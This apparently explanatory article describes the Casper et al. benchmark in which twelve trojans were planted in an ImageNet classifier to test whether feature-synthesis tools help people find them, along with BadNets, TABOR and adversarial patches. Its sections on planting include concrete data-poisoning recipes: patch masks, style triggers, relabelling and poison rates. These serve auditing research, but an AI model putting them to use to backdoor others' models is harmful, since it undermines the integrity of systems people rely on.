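# Finding trojans and flaws in large image classifiers with synthesized images

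## Trojans, spurious features and images made by optimization

Feature synthesis is a way of studying a neural network by building inputs that make it behave in some chosen way. For an image classifier, this means computing an image that pushes the network strongly toward one category, then asking a person what the image shows. Researchers hope the person will recognize what the network has learned to associate with that category, including associations that nobody intended or that somebody hid there on purpose. Such images have been made since 2009, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had found comparatively few bugs that nobody already knew about. They hid twelve faults in a network and counted how often people could name them from the images. Most of the direct evidence on whether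 people can find flaws this way comes from that experiment and a competition that grew out of it and ended in March 2024.

### What the classifier computes, and what its test set misses

The networks are ImageNet classifiers. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and researchers usually train classifiers on a version with about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "bell pepper" and "volcano". A classifier takes in a photograph as a list of numbers (about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are called activations, and the unit that produces each one is called a neuron.

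The last layer but one, the penultimate layer, boils the image down to a much shorter list. In the network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used for their visualizations, it had 4,096 entries. The final layer takes 1,000 different weighted sums of that list, one for each class. These sums are the logits. A logit can be any number, and one can think of it as the amount of evidence for its class. A function called the softmax then turns the logits $S_1, \dots, S_{1000}$ into probabilities:

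$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until it labels most of the training images correctly. Engineers then measure its accuracy on held-back images, usually chosen at random from the same collection. These images resemble the training images in every systematic respect, so the test can miss a classifier's reliance on patterns that hold only in that collection. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape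 and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the original test.

Position, in this example, is a spurious feature, a cue that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), "shortcut" means much the same. In the usual photographic example, most pictures of cows have grass in them, so a network can do well by treating grass as evidence for "cow", but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped because some hospitals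 had more pneumonia.

### Trojans

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that a particular input feature causes a wrong output chosen in advance. The input feature is the trigger, and the wrong label is the target class. Some trojans work on any image, while others work only on images of one class, the source class.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a trojan in a network that recognizes U.S. traffic signs. The trojan made the network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The yellow square is the trigger, "stop sign" is the source class and "speed limit" is the target class. The trojan worked on 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Accuracy on ordinary signs, averaged over the classes, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. The researchers then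 stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The trojan was planted by data poisoning. The attacker copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the target label and puts them in the training set. During ordinary training, the network then learns "yellow square means speed limit" the same way it learns any other regularity in its data.

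A buyer who tests a trojaned network on held-out photographs will find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the yellow square that triggers the trojan. Spurious features, by contrast, do appear in the test photographs. The cows there have grass behind them, so a network that relies on grass to recognize cows will still classify them correctly. In both cases the network has tied an output to the wrong feature of the input, and the accuracy score does not show it.

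### Making an image by optimization

The oldest feature-synthesis method is activation maximization, also called feature visualization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. One picks a quantity $f$ inside the network, either the activation of some neuron or the logit of some class, and searches for the image $x$ that makes it large:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, f(x) - R(x) \,\big]$$

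The term $R$ is a regularizer, a penalty on images that look unnatural. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the many forms it has taken. Simonyan and colleagues, to their knowledge the first to apply the method to ImageNet classifiers, used the simplest form. Their penalty is a constant times the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme colours.

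The search runs on the same machinery as training. In training, a program computes how the error would change with each weight, and nudges the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the program computes how $f$ would change with each pixel and nudges the pixels. Starting from a random or blank image $x_0$, it repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

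where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are step sizes chosen by trial. This is gradient ascent on the input. It finds a local peak of the objective, with no guarantee that a higher one does not exist elsewhere.

To synthesize an image of a class, most practitioners maximize the class's logit rather than its softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues explained that the probability of "bell pepper" also rises if the image merely lowers the evidence for the other 999 classes, and such an image need not look like a pepper. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that maximizing the logit for "hartebeest" tends to raise the logit for "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike, so the image may not show what is particular to hartebeests.

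Without the term $R$, the method mostly produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like fine-grained static to a person but that a classifier confidently labels "bell pepper". The search space is probably too large. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and training constrains the network only on that fraction, which gradient ascent is free to leave. Many minute, individually meaningless changes can add up to a large change in the logit. This also explains adversarial examples, which are photographs altered almost invisibly so that a network mislabels them. In one well-known case, a network labels an altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, identify another cause of the noise. Many networks have layers that sample their input at regular intervals, which leaves a checkerboard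 pattern in the gradient. They say they do not fully understand the effect.

Regularizers push the search back toward images that people can recognize. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly at every step, which removes noise but also weakens real edges. Others randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image a little before each step. A noise pattern that has to line up exactly with the network's filters loses its effect after a small shift, so its contributions cancel from one step to the next, while an eye or a patch of fur keeps its effect. Small changes are enough. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps.

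A stronger method confines the search to images that a separate image-generating network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it is harder to tell whether a given detail came from the classifier or the generator. Olah and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum from unconstrained noise to real photographs from a dataset. Any regularizer is a guess about what the answer will look like, so the search will tend to avoid triggers that the regularizer penalizes as unnatural.

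The search can also miss a trigger for a reason unrelated to noise. It usually returns one extreme example, and runs from different random starts often produce similar images. But a class with a trojan has at least two features that raise its logit. In the traffic-sign network, both the look of a speed-limit sign and the yellow square raise it, and the objective does not specify which should appear in the image.

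### Tools that need the flaw in the data

Most other tools for explaining image classifiers start from existing images. Saliency methods, also called feature attribution, mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. Simonyan and colleagues did this by computing how strongly the class score reacts to each pixel and drawing the results as a map. A simpler approach is to run a whole dataset through the network and look at the images that activate a given neuron most, often the top nine. These examples have the advantage of being real photographs, but they can be ambiguous. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the bird or the branch.

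For the traffic-sign network, these tools have a more basic problem. A saliency map of a normal stop sign will mark parts of the stop sign. It can mark the yellow square only if the auditor already has an image containing one, and then the auditor hardly needs the map, because the wrong label is already visible. This is the main argument for synthesis, and Casper and colleagues make it in general form. A tool that works through a dataset can describe the network's behaviour only on features in that dataset. An attacker's trigger is by design missing from the auditor's data, and so are many of the unusual inputs the network will receive after release. A tool that constructs its inputs from the network itself doesn't have this limit, because the association with the trigger is somewhere in the weights and the gradient can in principle lead to it.

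*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability methods, gives a related reason for putting a person at the end of the process. People can't list every kind of offensive sentence in advance, but they can usually recognize one. Similarly, an auditor using a synthesis tool doesn't have to think of yellow squares beforehand, only to recognize one.

Like synthesis, inspecting a network's weights directly requires no triggering data. Gu and colleagues tried this on their own trojans. In a small network for handwritten digits, they could see first-layer filters specialized for the trigger, but they found no such filters in their traffic-sign network. They did find neurons near the end of that network that responded only to the trigger, but they did so by comparing activations on clean images with activations on images containing the trigger, and an auditor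 would not have the second set of images.

The argument shows only that synthesis could reveal an unseen trigger. A synthesized image is not a real input, and a person may recognize nothing in it, or may recognize something other than what affects the network's output. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic patch that looks to people like a familiar object may fool the classifier through a texture that nobody notices. Räuker and colleagues therefore insist that an interpretation is a hypothesis, and that it should be believed only when someone derives a prediction from it and the prediction holds.

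Nguyen and colleagues used synthesized images to find a spurious association in a captioning network, which describes pictures in words. They synthesized images that would make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. This suggested that the network associated branches with birds. To test this, they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch and erased the bird with Photoshop. The network's caption still mentioned a bird.

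### Why researchers plant the flaws

One good case is weak evidence of how often a method works, and successes are hard to count on ordinary networks because nobody has a list of their flaws. If an auditor looks at a picture and says "this seems to be fur", there is no list to check the answer against. If the auditor finds nothing, the tool may have failed, or there may have been nothing to find.

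Planting a flaw solves this. The experimenter knows the trigger and the target class, so they can show the synthesized images to people who know neither and mark their answers right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small version of this test by training a classifier on images with the colour channels in the wrong order, a programming mistake that might never show up in accuracy scores. The images they then synthesized had the wrong colours. Räuker and colleagues argued for making such tests standard, building on an earlier proposal to judge tools by whether they help a person find flaws that an adversary has implanted. Trojans suit these tests because each one ties a specific feature to a specific output. They also allow saliency methods to be compared with synthesis methods, as Casper's MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), explains. The experimenter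 can give images with the trigger to the saliency methods, which cannot work without them, and withhold them from the synthesis methods.

Trojans differ from natural flaws in that networks tend to learn them as unusually strong associations, and Casper and colleagues concede that they may be much easier to find than the bugs of a real system. If so, a high score on trojans would be weak evidence that a tool works in practice, and a low score should be stronger evidence that it doesn't. They are reluctant to read a low score that way, though, because their test has only twelve trojans and relies on multiple-choice questions, so a poor result could partly reflect the survey's design.

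## How the twelve-trojan experiment was set up

Casper and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned it (continued its training) for two epochs, or passes through the training photographs. Most of the photographs were the usual ones with the usual labels. A small share had a trigger and a wrong label, as in the poisoned traffic-sign data, and from these the one network learned all twelve trojans. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on ordinary validation photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

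The traffic-sign trojan had lowered its network's accuracy by only 0.7 points. A buyer who knew the original ResNet-50's accuracy might well notice a 2.9-point drop, but Casper and colleagues weren't trying to fool such a buyer. Although security researchers worry most about triggers too faint for a person to see, this experiment needed ones that a person could see and name. The team therefore picked things that most people would recognize and that look different from one another, such as a smiley face, a strawberry and a fork.

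The researchers drew each target class at random from the 1,000 classes, and likewise each source class where a trojan had one, so the trigger and the target are unrelated. Nobody could guess from the word "cicada" that the trigger is a fork. By contrast, an ordinary spurious cue usually occurs together with its class in the world, as grass does with cows, so an auditor may suspect grass before looking at any synthesized image.

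### Patches, styles and natural features

The patch trojans resemble the yellow square on the stop sign. Casper and colleagues took a small picture of 64 by 64 pixels, for example a clownfish, and pasted it at a random place in a training photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, where it covered about 8% of the area. They then changed the photograph's label to the target class, which for the clownfish is "albatross". Before pasting, they shifted the patch's colours at random, added random noise to its pixels and blurred its edges. One can write the poisoned image as

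$$x' = m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $p$ is the altered patch in its random position, $\odot$ is multiplication pixel by pixel, and $m$ is a mask that equals 1 in the middle of the patch and fades to 0 at its edge.

The patch fades at its edges because hard edges would form a sharp square outline, which the network could have learned instead of the clownfish. A person who looked at a synthesized image and answered "clownfish" would then have matched the answer key but been wrong about what sets off the trojan. The random colours and noise probably help in a similar way, by making it harder for the network to rely on exact pixel values.

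In a style trojan, the trigger is the look of the whole image, so no single region contains it. Style transfer repaints one picture with the textures and colours of another while leaving its contents mostly in place. Casper and colleagues used four reference pictures, of a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain. A photograph of a ladle repainted in the style of wood grain still shows a ladle, but its label in the poisoned data is "capuchin", a kind of monkey.

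For the natural-feature trojans, Casper and colleagues changed only the labels of training photographs, not the pixels. For example, they used a ready-made detector to find photographs that already contained a fork and relabelled them "cicada". They chose only triggers that were not ImageNet classes, because a correct label for the trigger would have competed with the planted one. They think these may be the most realistic trojans of the set, since any network trained on ImageNet will learn to associate forks with food, and theirs learned to associate forks with cicadas in much the same way.

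Unlike a blurred clownfish patch, natural triggers such as forks appear in the ordinary validation set. The detector picked out about 1 training photograph in 1,500 for each natural trigger. If forks are equally common among the 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 of them contain one, and at the trojan's measured success rate the network would label about ten of those "cicada". An auditor who looked through every validation photograph wrongly labeled "cicada" might notice the forks without synthesizing anything. Casper and colleagues did not compare the synthesis tools with this procedure.

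### Triggers that need a particular kind of photograph

Casper and colleagues call a trojan "universal" if it works on any photograph and "class-universal" if it works only on photographs from a source class. Half of the patch and style trojans are universal and half are class-universal. All the natural-feature trojans are universal. The researchers included class-universal trojans because some real failures come from a new combination of features rather than from one confusing feature.

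Class-universal trojans take some extra work to plant. If the only training images with a green star were wallets labeled "orangutan", the network could learn that a green star means "orangutan" and ignore the wallet. So for every poisoned image of this kind, Casper and colleagues added a balancing image, which has the same trigger on a photograph from another class but keeps the correct label. For example, a teapot with a star is still labeled "teapot". Neither the star nor the wallet alone then predicts "orangutan", so the network has to learn the combination.

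Here are the twelve trojans with the target classes and success rates that Casper and colleagues list. The trojan success rate is the share of validation images carrying the trigger that the network sends to the target class. (A vizsla is a breed of dog and a spoonbill is a wading bird.)

| Trigger | Type | Scope | Source class | Target class | Trojan success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Universal | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
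| Clownfish | Patch | Universal | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Class-universal | Wallet | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Class-universal | Red wolf | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Universal | Any | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Universal | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Class-universal | Piggy bank | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Class-universal | Ladle | Capuchin | 82.0% |
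| Fork | Natural feature | Universal | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Universal | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Universal | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Universal | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The same network also contains four more natural-feature trojans, which Casper and colleagues kept secret for the later competition.

The patch and style trojans work on 82% to 100% of images, and the natural-feature trojans on 30.8% to 42.8%. Two features of the planting procedure may explain the gap, though nobody has tested either. First, a clownfish patch looks nearly the same each time, while forks vary in size, angle and surroundings. Second, Casper and colleagues set the detector's confidence threshold so that it would flag a fixed share of the photographs. Photographs in which it detected a fork with less confidence kept their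 correct labels, so the network probably trained on many photographs of forks that were not labeled "cicada". Even so, 30.8% is a very high rate for a trigger and a target class that have no connection outside the poisoned data.

The trojans were apparently stronger in an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used the same twelve triggers and targets. That version reported that every patch and style trojan fooled the network on at least 85% of images, that all but one of the natural-feature trojans did so on at least 50%, and that the accuracy loss was below 2 points. It is unclear whether the network changed between the versions or only the way of measuring it. The figures in the table come from the published version.

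### How many poisoned images it took

Casper and colleagues poisoned 1 in every 3,000 training images for the patch and style trojans, and relabelled about 1 in every 1,500 for each natural-feature trojan. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so the doses are

$$\frac{1{,}280{,}000}{3{,}000} \approx 430 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1{,}280{,}000}{1{,}500} \approx 850$$

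images. They state the rate for natural features per trojan. For patches and styles they leave this open, and the figure of 430 assumes that they meant the same thing there. If the four trojans of one type shared a dose, each had only about 110 images.

The trojan images were a small share of the 1.28 million training images but a large share of their target classes, because ImageNet has only about 1,280 training photographs per class. With 430 smiley-face images added, about a quarter of the images labelled "bullfrog" during fine-tuning had a smiley face on them. With 850 fork photographs added, about 40% of the images labelled "cicada" had a fork in them. Such high proportions may help explain why networks learn trojans as unusually strong associations.

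For a class-universal trojan, the poisoned images also make up a large share of the source class. The poisoned images for the green star must all be wallets, and 430 of them would be about a third of the wallets in the training set.

If the secret trojans got the same dose as the other natural-feature trojans, the sixteen trojans involve about 10,000 wrong labels, or 0.8% of the training set. Wrong predictions on photographs that naturally contain a trigger explain little of the lost accuracy. At an estimated 33 such photographs per trojan, the eight natural-feature trojans would cause fewer than a hundred errors among the 50,000 validation photographs, or about 0.2 of the 2.9 points lost. The fine-tuning must have caused the rest in some other way.

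### The survey

Casper and colleagues used each of nine synthesis tools to try to reconstruct each of the twelve triggers. Each tool made 100 images per trojan, and a program kept the ten with the best loss, the number that the tool's optimization is designed to minimize. Nobody chose the images by eye, so the experimenters, who knew the triggers, could not favour pictures that happened to look like them. However, the ten images with the best loss may not be the ten that a person would find most informative.

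They then ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that showed the images from all nine together. They sent each survey to 100 contractors and barred anyone who had taken one survey from taking another, so the design called for 1,000 different people. Otherwise, someone who had seen a clear fork from one tool would recognize a much vaguer fork from the next, and the second tool would score higher than its own images deserved.

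For each trojan, a participant saw the ten images and picked one of eight options. In their example question, Casper and colleagues explain that algorithms synthesized the images and then ask, "Which of the 8 images below do they remind you of?" The question doesn't mention the network or the target class. Participants only had to judge what the pictures looked like, not work out what a classifier was doing. The recognition rate is the share of participants who picked the true trigger, and guessing gives 12.5%.

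The options for patch and style trojans were pictures, and those for natural features were words. Casper and colleagues aimed for moderate difficulty by choosing wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour or meaning. Judging by the word lists, the difficulty varied. The alternatives to "donut" were muffin, cake, baguette, cupcake, Danish, pie and croissant, and those to "sandwich" were seven other kinds of food. The alternatives to "fork" were car, oven, refrigerator, bowl, laptop, faucet and stapler. A blurry image of something thin with prongs is enough to choose a fork over a refrigerator, but a blurry image of something round and brown could be any of several pastries. One can fairly compare two tools on the same trojan, because their participants had the same options, but comparing results across trojans, such as donut and fork, is less reliable.

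The multiple-choice format can make a tool look better than it is, because an auditor in the field has no list of eight candidates and has to come up with "clownfish" from the picture alone. The survey also had no option for saying that the images looked like nothing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They suspect that participants who had to choose from useless images did not choose at random, and that coloured noise sometimes resembled the correct option a little more than the others. If the noise looks more like a wrong option, most people will pick that one, and the recognition rate will drop below the 12.5% expected by chance. A rate somewhat above or below chance on a single trojan is therefore weak evidence about the tool.

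Each survey also contained an attention check, a question about a synthesized image whose subject was obvious. Casper and colleagues threw out the responses of everyone who failed it, and they do not report how many that was. This leaves the exact sample size uncertain. They speak of 1,000 participants in all and give each result as a proportion of 100 people, but they also say that they sent each survey to 100 contractors and then excluded some. Either they recruited replacements or some of the proportions rest on fewer than 100 answers. (There is a smaller mismatch in the number of questions, which is 13 in the main text and 12 in the appendix. Twelve trojans and one check make 13. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the rules that the university's computer science laboratory published for the competition, mentions 12 questions, which presumably leaves out the check.)

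The missing number turns out not to matter much. The standard error of a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and it is largest at $p = 0.5$, where 100 people give 0.05. If a fifth of the participants had failed the check, the remaining 80 would give 0.056. Two tools measured on 100 people each have to differ by about 14 percentage points on a given trojan before the difference clearly exceeds what chance could produce, and with 80 people each the figure is about 15 or 16.

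These error bars reflect only the chance variation in who took the survey. They leave out variation in the images a tool produced, the twelve triggers the experimenters chose, and the one network they trained. With only four trojans of each type, the average for a type could shift a good deal if someone repeated the experiment with four others. Reducing this uncertainty would require more trojans and networks rather than more participants.

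### What the tools knew in advance

The experimenters gave each tool the target class, so a tool looking for the fork started with "cicada" and did not have to identify it as the trojaned class. For the class-universal trojans, the tools that insert their images into photographs also received the source class. For example, they developed the trigger for "orangutan" on photographs of wallets. The feature-visualization tools did not need the source class because they build an image without a background photograph.

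TABOR, a program that searches for trojan triggers, normally looks for a small change in one part of the image. For the style trojans, Casper and colleagues loosened its settings so that the change could cover the whole image. TABOR would have had no chance otherwise, but the looser settings amounted to a further hint, because an auditor who did not know what kind of trigger to expect would not know which settings to use. The researchers had also tuned TABOR for their ImageNet trojans, after first reproducing its original results on small triggers.

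In his thesis, Casper calls tests of this kind, in which the tools have no data containing the trigger, the stringent version of the benchmark. The tests are fairly generous in other respects. Casper and colleagues have in mind an engineer who already suspects that a network has learned something undesirable about a specific output but doesn't know which inputs would reveal it. For example, the maker of a traffic-sign reader has good reason to worry that it will read stop signs as speed limits, and could run a synthesis tool on that pair of classes without any evidence of tampering. When an application has a few dangerous mistakes, it is reasonable to assume that the engineer knows where to look.

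Someone who downloads an ImageNet classifier from a stranger doesn't know whether it has a trojan, and if it has one, any of the 1,000 classes could be the target. Repeating the experiment's procedure for every class would mean making 100,000 images with each tool and having a person look at 10,000 of them, which is tedious but possible. Class-universal trojans are much harder to search for, because the auditor would have to try all 999,000 pairs of target and source classes.

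Every trojan question in the survey had a correct answer among its options, so the participants never saw images for a class without a trojan and could not raise a false alarm. A real search would consist mostly of such classes, which would make it harder as well as longer. Synthesized images of a normal class can look strange, and the auditor would have to decide whether an odd shape is a planted trigger, an accidental flaw or just the way the tool renders that class.

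In this network, 16 of the 1,000 classes are targets. If an auditor recognized all 16 triggers and wrongly suspected only 5% of the healthy classes, there would still be about 49 false alarms, or three for every real trojan. The experiment doesn't estimate the false-alarm rate, so its recognition rates can't be used to calculate the chance that an auditor's suspicion is right. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes trojan benchmarks as "a basic sanity check" on interpretability tools, which seems about right for a test that supplies the target class. A tool that fails to show people the fork when given "cicada" as the target is unlikely to do better when it has to find that class first.

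## How the nine synthesis methods make their images

All nine methods start from the trojaned ResNet-50 and a target class such as "cicada", and use gradients to find inputs that raise the network's output for that class. They differ in what the gradients adjust, such as pixels or the activations inside an image generator. This choice acts as a prior, a built-in assumption about what the trigger looks like.

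Five of the tools minimize the cross-entropy loss for the target class $c$, at least in their first stage:

$$L_c(x) = -\log P_c(x)$$

Here $P_c(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ for the image $x$. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The other four tools are forms of feature visualization that maximize a logit or an activation.

### TABOR

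TABOR comes from security research. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, built it to decide whether a network contains a trojan and, if so, to reconstruct the trigger. It extends an earlier program called Neural Cleanse, which runs the planting procedure backwards. An attacker who plants a patch trojan chooses the mask $m$ and the patch $p$ himself. Neural Cleanse treats them as unknowns and searches for values that send a set of clean photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the target class:

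$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_c\big(m \odot p + (1-m) \odot x_i\big)$$

The same mask and pattern have to work on all the photographs, whereas an ordinary adversarial example has a perturbation made for one photograph.

This search always returns something. Guo and colleagues ran it on a clean and a trojaned traffic-sign classifier and got "triggers" from both, because an ordinary network also has patterns that push many inputs toward a class. Some of the false triggers were very large or scattered over the image. Others had a plausible size but covered the sign itself. Even when the search found the real trigger, the reconstruction was larger than the original. TABOR therefore adds four penalties to the loss:

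$$\begin{aligned}
R_1 &= \lambda_1 E(m) + \lambda_2 E(p') \\
R_2 &= \lambda_3\, s(m) + \lambda_4\, s(p') \\
R_3 &= \lambda_5\, L_{y_i}\big((1-m) \odot x_i\big) \\
R_4 &= \lambda_6\, L_c(m \odot p)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $p' = (1-m) \odot p$ is the part of the pattern outside the mask, $y_i$ is the true label of photograph $x_i$, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The function $E$ adds the $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) to the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares), so $R_1$ penalizes large triggers. $R_2$ penalizes scattered ones through the function

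$$s(m) = \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j})^2$$

which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring entries. Suppose a mask contains 100 ones and is zero elsewhere. If the ones form a 10 by 10 block away from the image's border, only the 40 places where the block meets the zeros contribute, and $s(m) = 40$. If the 100 ones all lie apart from one another, each contributes four differences, and $s(m) = 400$.

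$R_3$ blanks out the area under the mask and requires the network to label the rest of the photograph correctly, which rules out triggers that cover the sign. $R_4$ places the trigger alone on a black background and requires the network to output the target class. Together with the size penalty, this reduces the trigger to the part that produces the wrong label. The program starts with small weights. It regularly pastes the current trigger into clean photographs, raises all the weights if the network assigns enough of them to the target class, and lowers the weights if it assigns too few.

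Guo and colleagues designed the penalties for simple shapes in the corner of an image. On ImageNet networks they tested black squares and the Firefox logo, 20 to 100 pixels wide, always in the same place. The twelve trojans differ from these, which probably makes TABOR less effective. None of the four penalties restricts the colours inside the mask, so the program can fill a compact region with noise. The mask also stays in one place for every photograph, so patterns that work only when they line up exactly with the network's filters can survive.

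The green star and strawberry trojans work only on images of wallets and red wolves. $R_4$ penalizes triggers that don't work on a black background, so it should penalize the correct triggers for these two trojans. The size of this effect depends on the weight $\lambda_6$ that Casper and colleagues chose when they tuned TABOR.

The looser settings for the style trojans include a uniform mask, which blends one fixed pattern into every photograph at the same strength across the whole image. A fixed pattern can't reproduce style transfer, because the strokes of wood grain follow the outline of each ladle. Casper and colleagues liken TABOR's images for these trojans to random noise.

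### Feature visualization with waves

Four of the nine tools are versions of feature visualization. Each represents the image in one of two ways, Fourier or CPPN, and maximizes either the target class's logit or the activations of ten neurons inside the network. Casper and colleagues ran all four with Lucent, a public software library.

The Fourier version relies on the fact that one can write any image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of light to fine stripes. The program stores a coefficient $z_k$ for each wave, where $k$ is the number of times the wave repeats across the image, and it adjusts these coefficients instead of pixels. Before adding up the waves, it scales each one down according to its frequency, roughly as

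$$\hat{x}_k = \frac{z_k}{k}$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the strength of the wave in the finished image. The scaling imitates photographs, in which broad waves are much stronger than fine ones.

The effect on the search follows from the chain rule. Let $f$ be the quantity to maximize. A gradient step with step size $\epsilon$ changes the coefficient by

$$\Delta z_k = \epsilon \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\epsilon}{k} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{x}_k}$$

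so it changes the wave in the image by

$$\Delta \hat{x}_k = \frac{\Delta z_k}{k} = \frac{\epsilon}{k^2} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{x}_k}$$

If the gradient is equally strong for a wave that repeats once and a wave that repeats 100 times, the second wave grows 10,000 times more slowly. With Adam, a common optimizer that evens out step sizes, the factor is closer to 100. High-frequency noise, the main problem in activation maximization, therefore builds up after the broad shapes have formed.

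In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues call this preconditioning and doubt that it counts as regularization. Unlike a penalty, it does not change which image is best, but it changes the search's path and so affects which local peak the search ends on. It is a weak prior because the search tends toward smooth images early on but can still reach any image, including one with fine noise if the gradient consistently pushes that way.

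The method also treats colour this way. The red, green and blue values of a pixel in a photograph usually rise and fall together. The method uses these correlations, measured in the training set, to form uncorrelated combinations of the three values. The program adjusts these combinations, so that steps toward natural colours are as easy as steps toward garish ones.

### Feature visualization with a drawing network

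The CPPN version follows *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article about replacing pixels with other descriptions of an image through which gradients can pass. A CPPN, or compositional pattern-producing network, is a small neural network that takes the position $(u, v)$ of a pixel and returns its colour:

$$(r, g, b) = g_\theta(u, v)$$

To draw an image, the program runs the CPPN once for every position. It then gives the image to the classifier, computes the gradient of the target logit with respect to each pixel, and backpropagates the gradients through the CPPN to its weights $\theta$. The gradients adjust only the weights, as *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL* (2018) explains, and the weights determine the pixels.

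This constrains the image more than the Fourier version does. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same position, so a network made of smooth functions gives them almost the same colour unless its weights make it change very abruptly. Each weight also affects the whole image, so the program cannot change a single pixel to raise the logit slightly. The results tend to be smooth shapes with clean outlines, which is why artists use CPPNs. The constraint contains no information about what objects look like, so if a fork appears in a CPPN image for "cicada", its shape must have come from the classifier. Finely detailed textures such as elephant skin are probably harder for a CPPN to draw.

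### How the ten inner neurons were chosen

The two remaining feature-visualization tools visualize neurons in the penultimate layer instead of the target logit. In a ResNet-50 this layer has 2,048 neurons. To choose which ones to visualize, Casper and colleagues passed validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and measured how much the target logit rose. They chose the ten neurons with the largest average rise.

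One can work out what this procedure selects, because the target logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations $a_j$:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, a_j$$

Doubling $a_j$ adds $w_{cj}\, a_j$ to the logit. The average rise over the photographs is $w_{cj}\, \bar{a}_j$, the weight times the neuron's mean activation. So the procedure ranks neurons by their average contribution to the target logit on ordinary photographs, where the trigger is absent or rare.

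A neuron that responds only to the trigger will rank low. Suppose one neuron responds to wings, with a weight of 0.1 and a mean activation of 0.5, and another responds only to clownfish patches, with a weight of 1 and a mean activation of 0.01. The wing neuron scores 0.05 and the clownfish neuron 0.01, although a clownfish patch would raise the logit far more than any wing. Gu and colleagues found such trigger-only neurons in their traffic-sign network. If the ResNet-50 has them too, the ranking may have left them out. Casper and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They suspect instead that the network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many neurons, and that visualizing neurons one by one adds irrelevant features.

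The survey participants therefore saw one image for each of ten different neurons, whereas with the target-logit versions they saw ten images for the same logit. Some runs of the library's code failed, and when all ten runs for a neuron failed, Casper and colleagues showed a plain grey image instead. This happened with both the Fourier and the CPPN versions.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small picture that makes a classifier output a chosen class when someone adds it to a scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a network labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch designed for "toaster" on the table, the network labeled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

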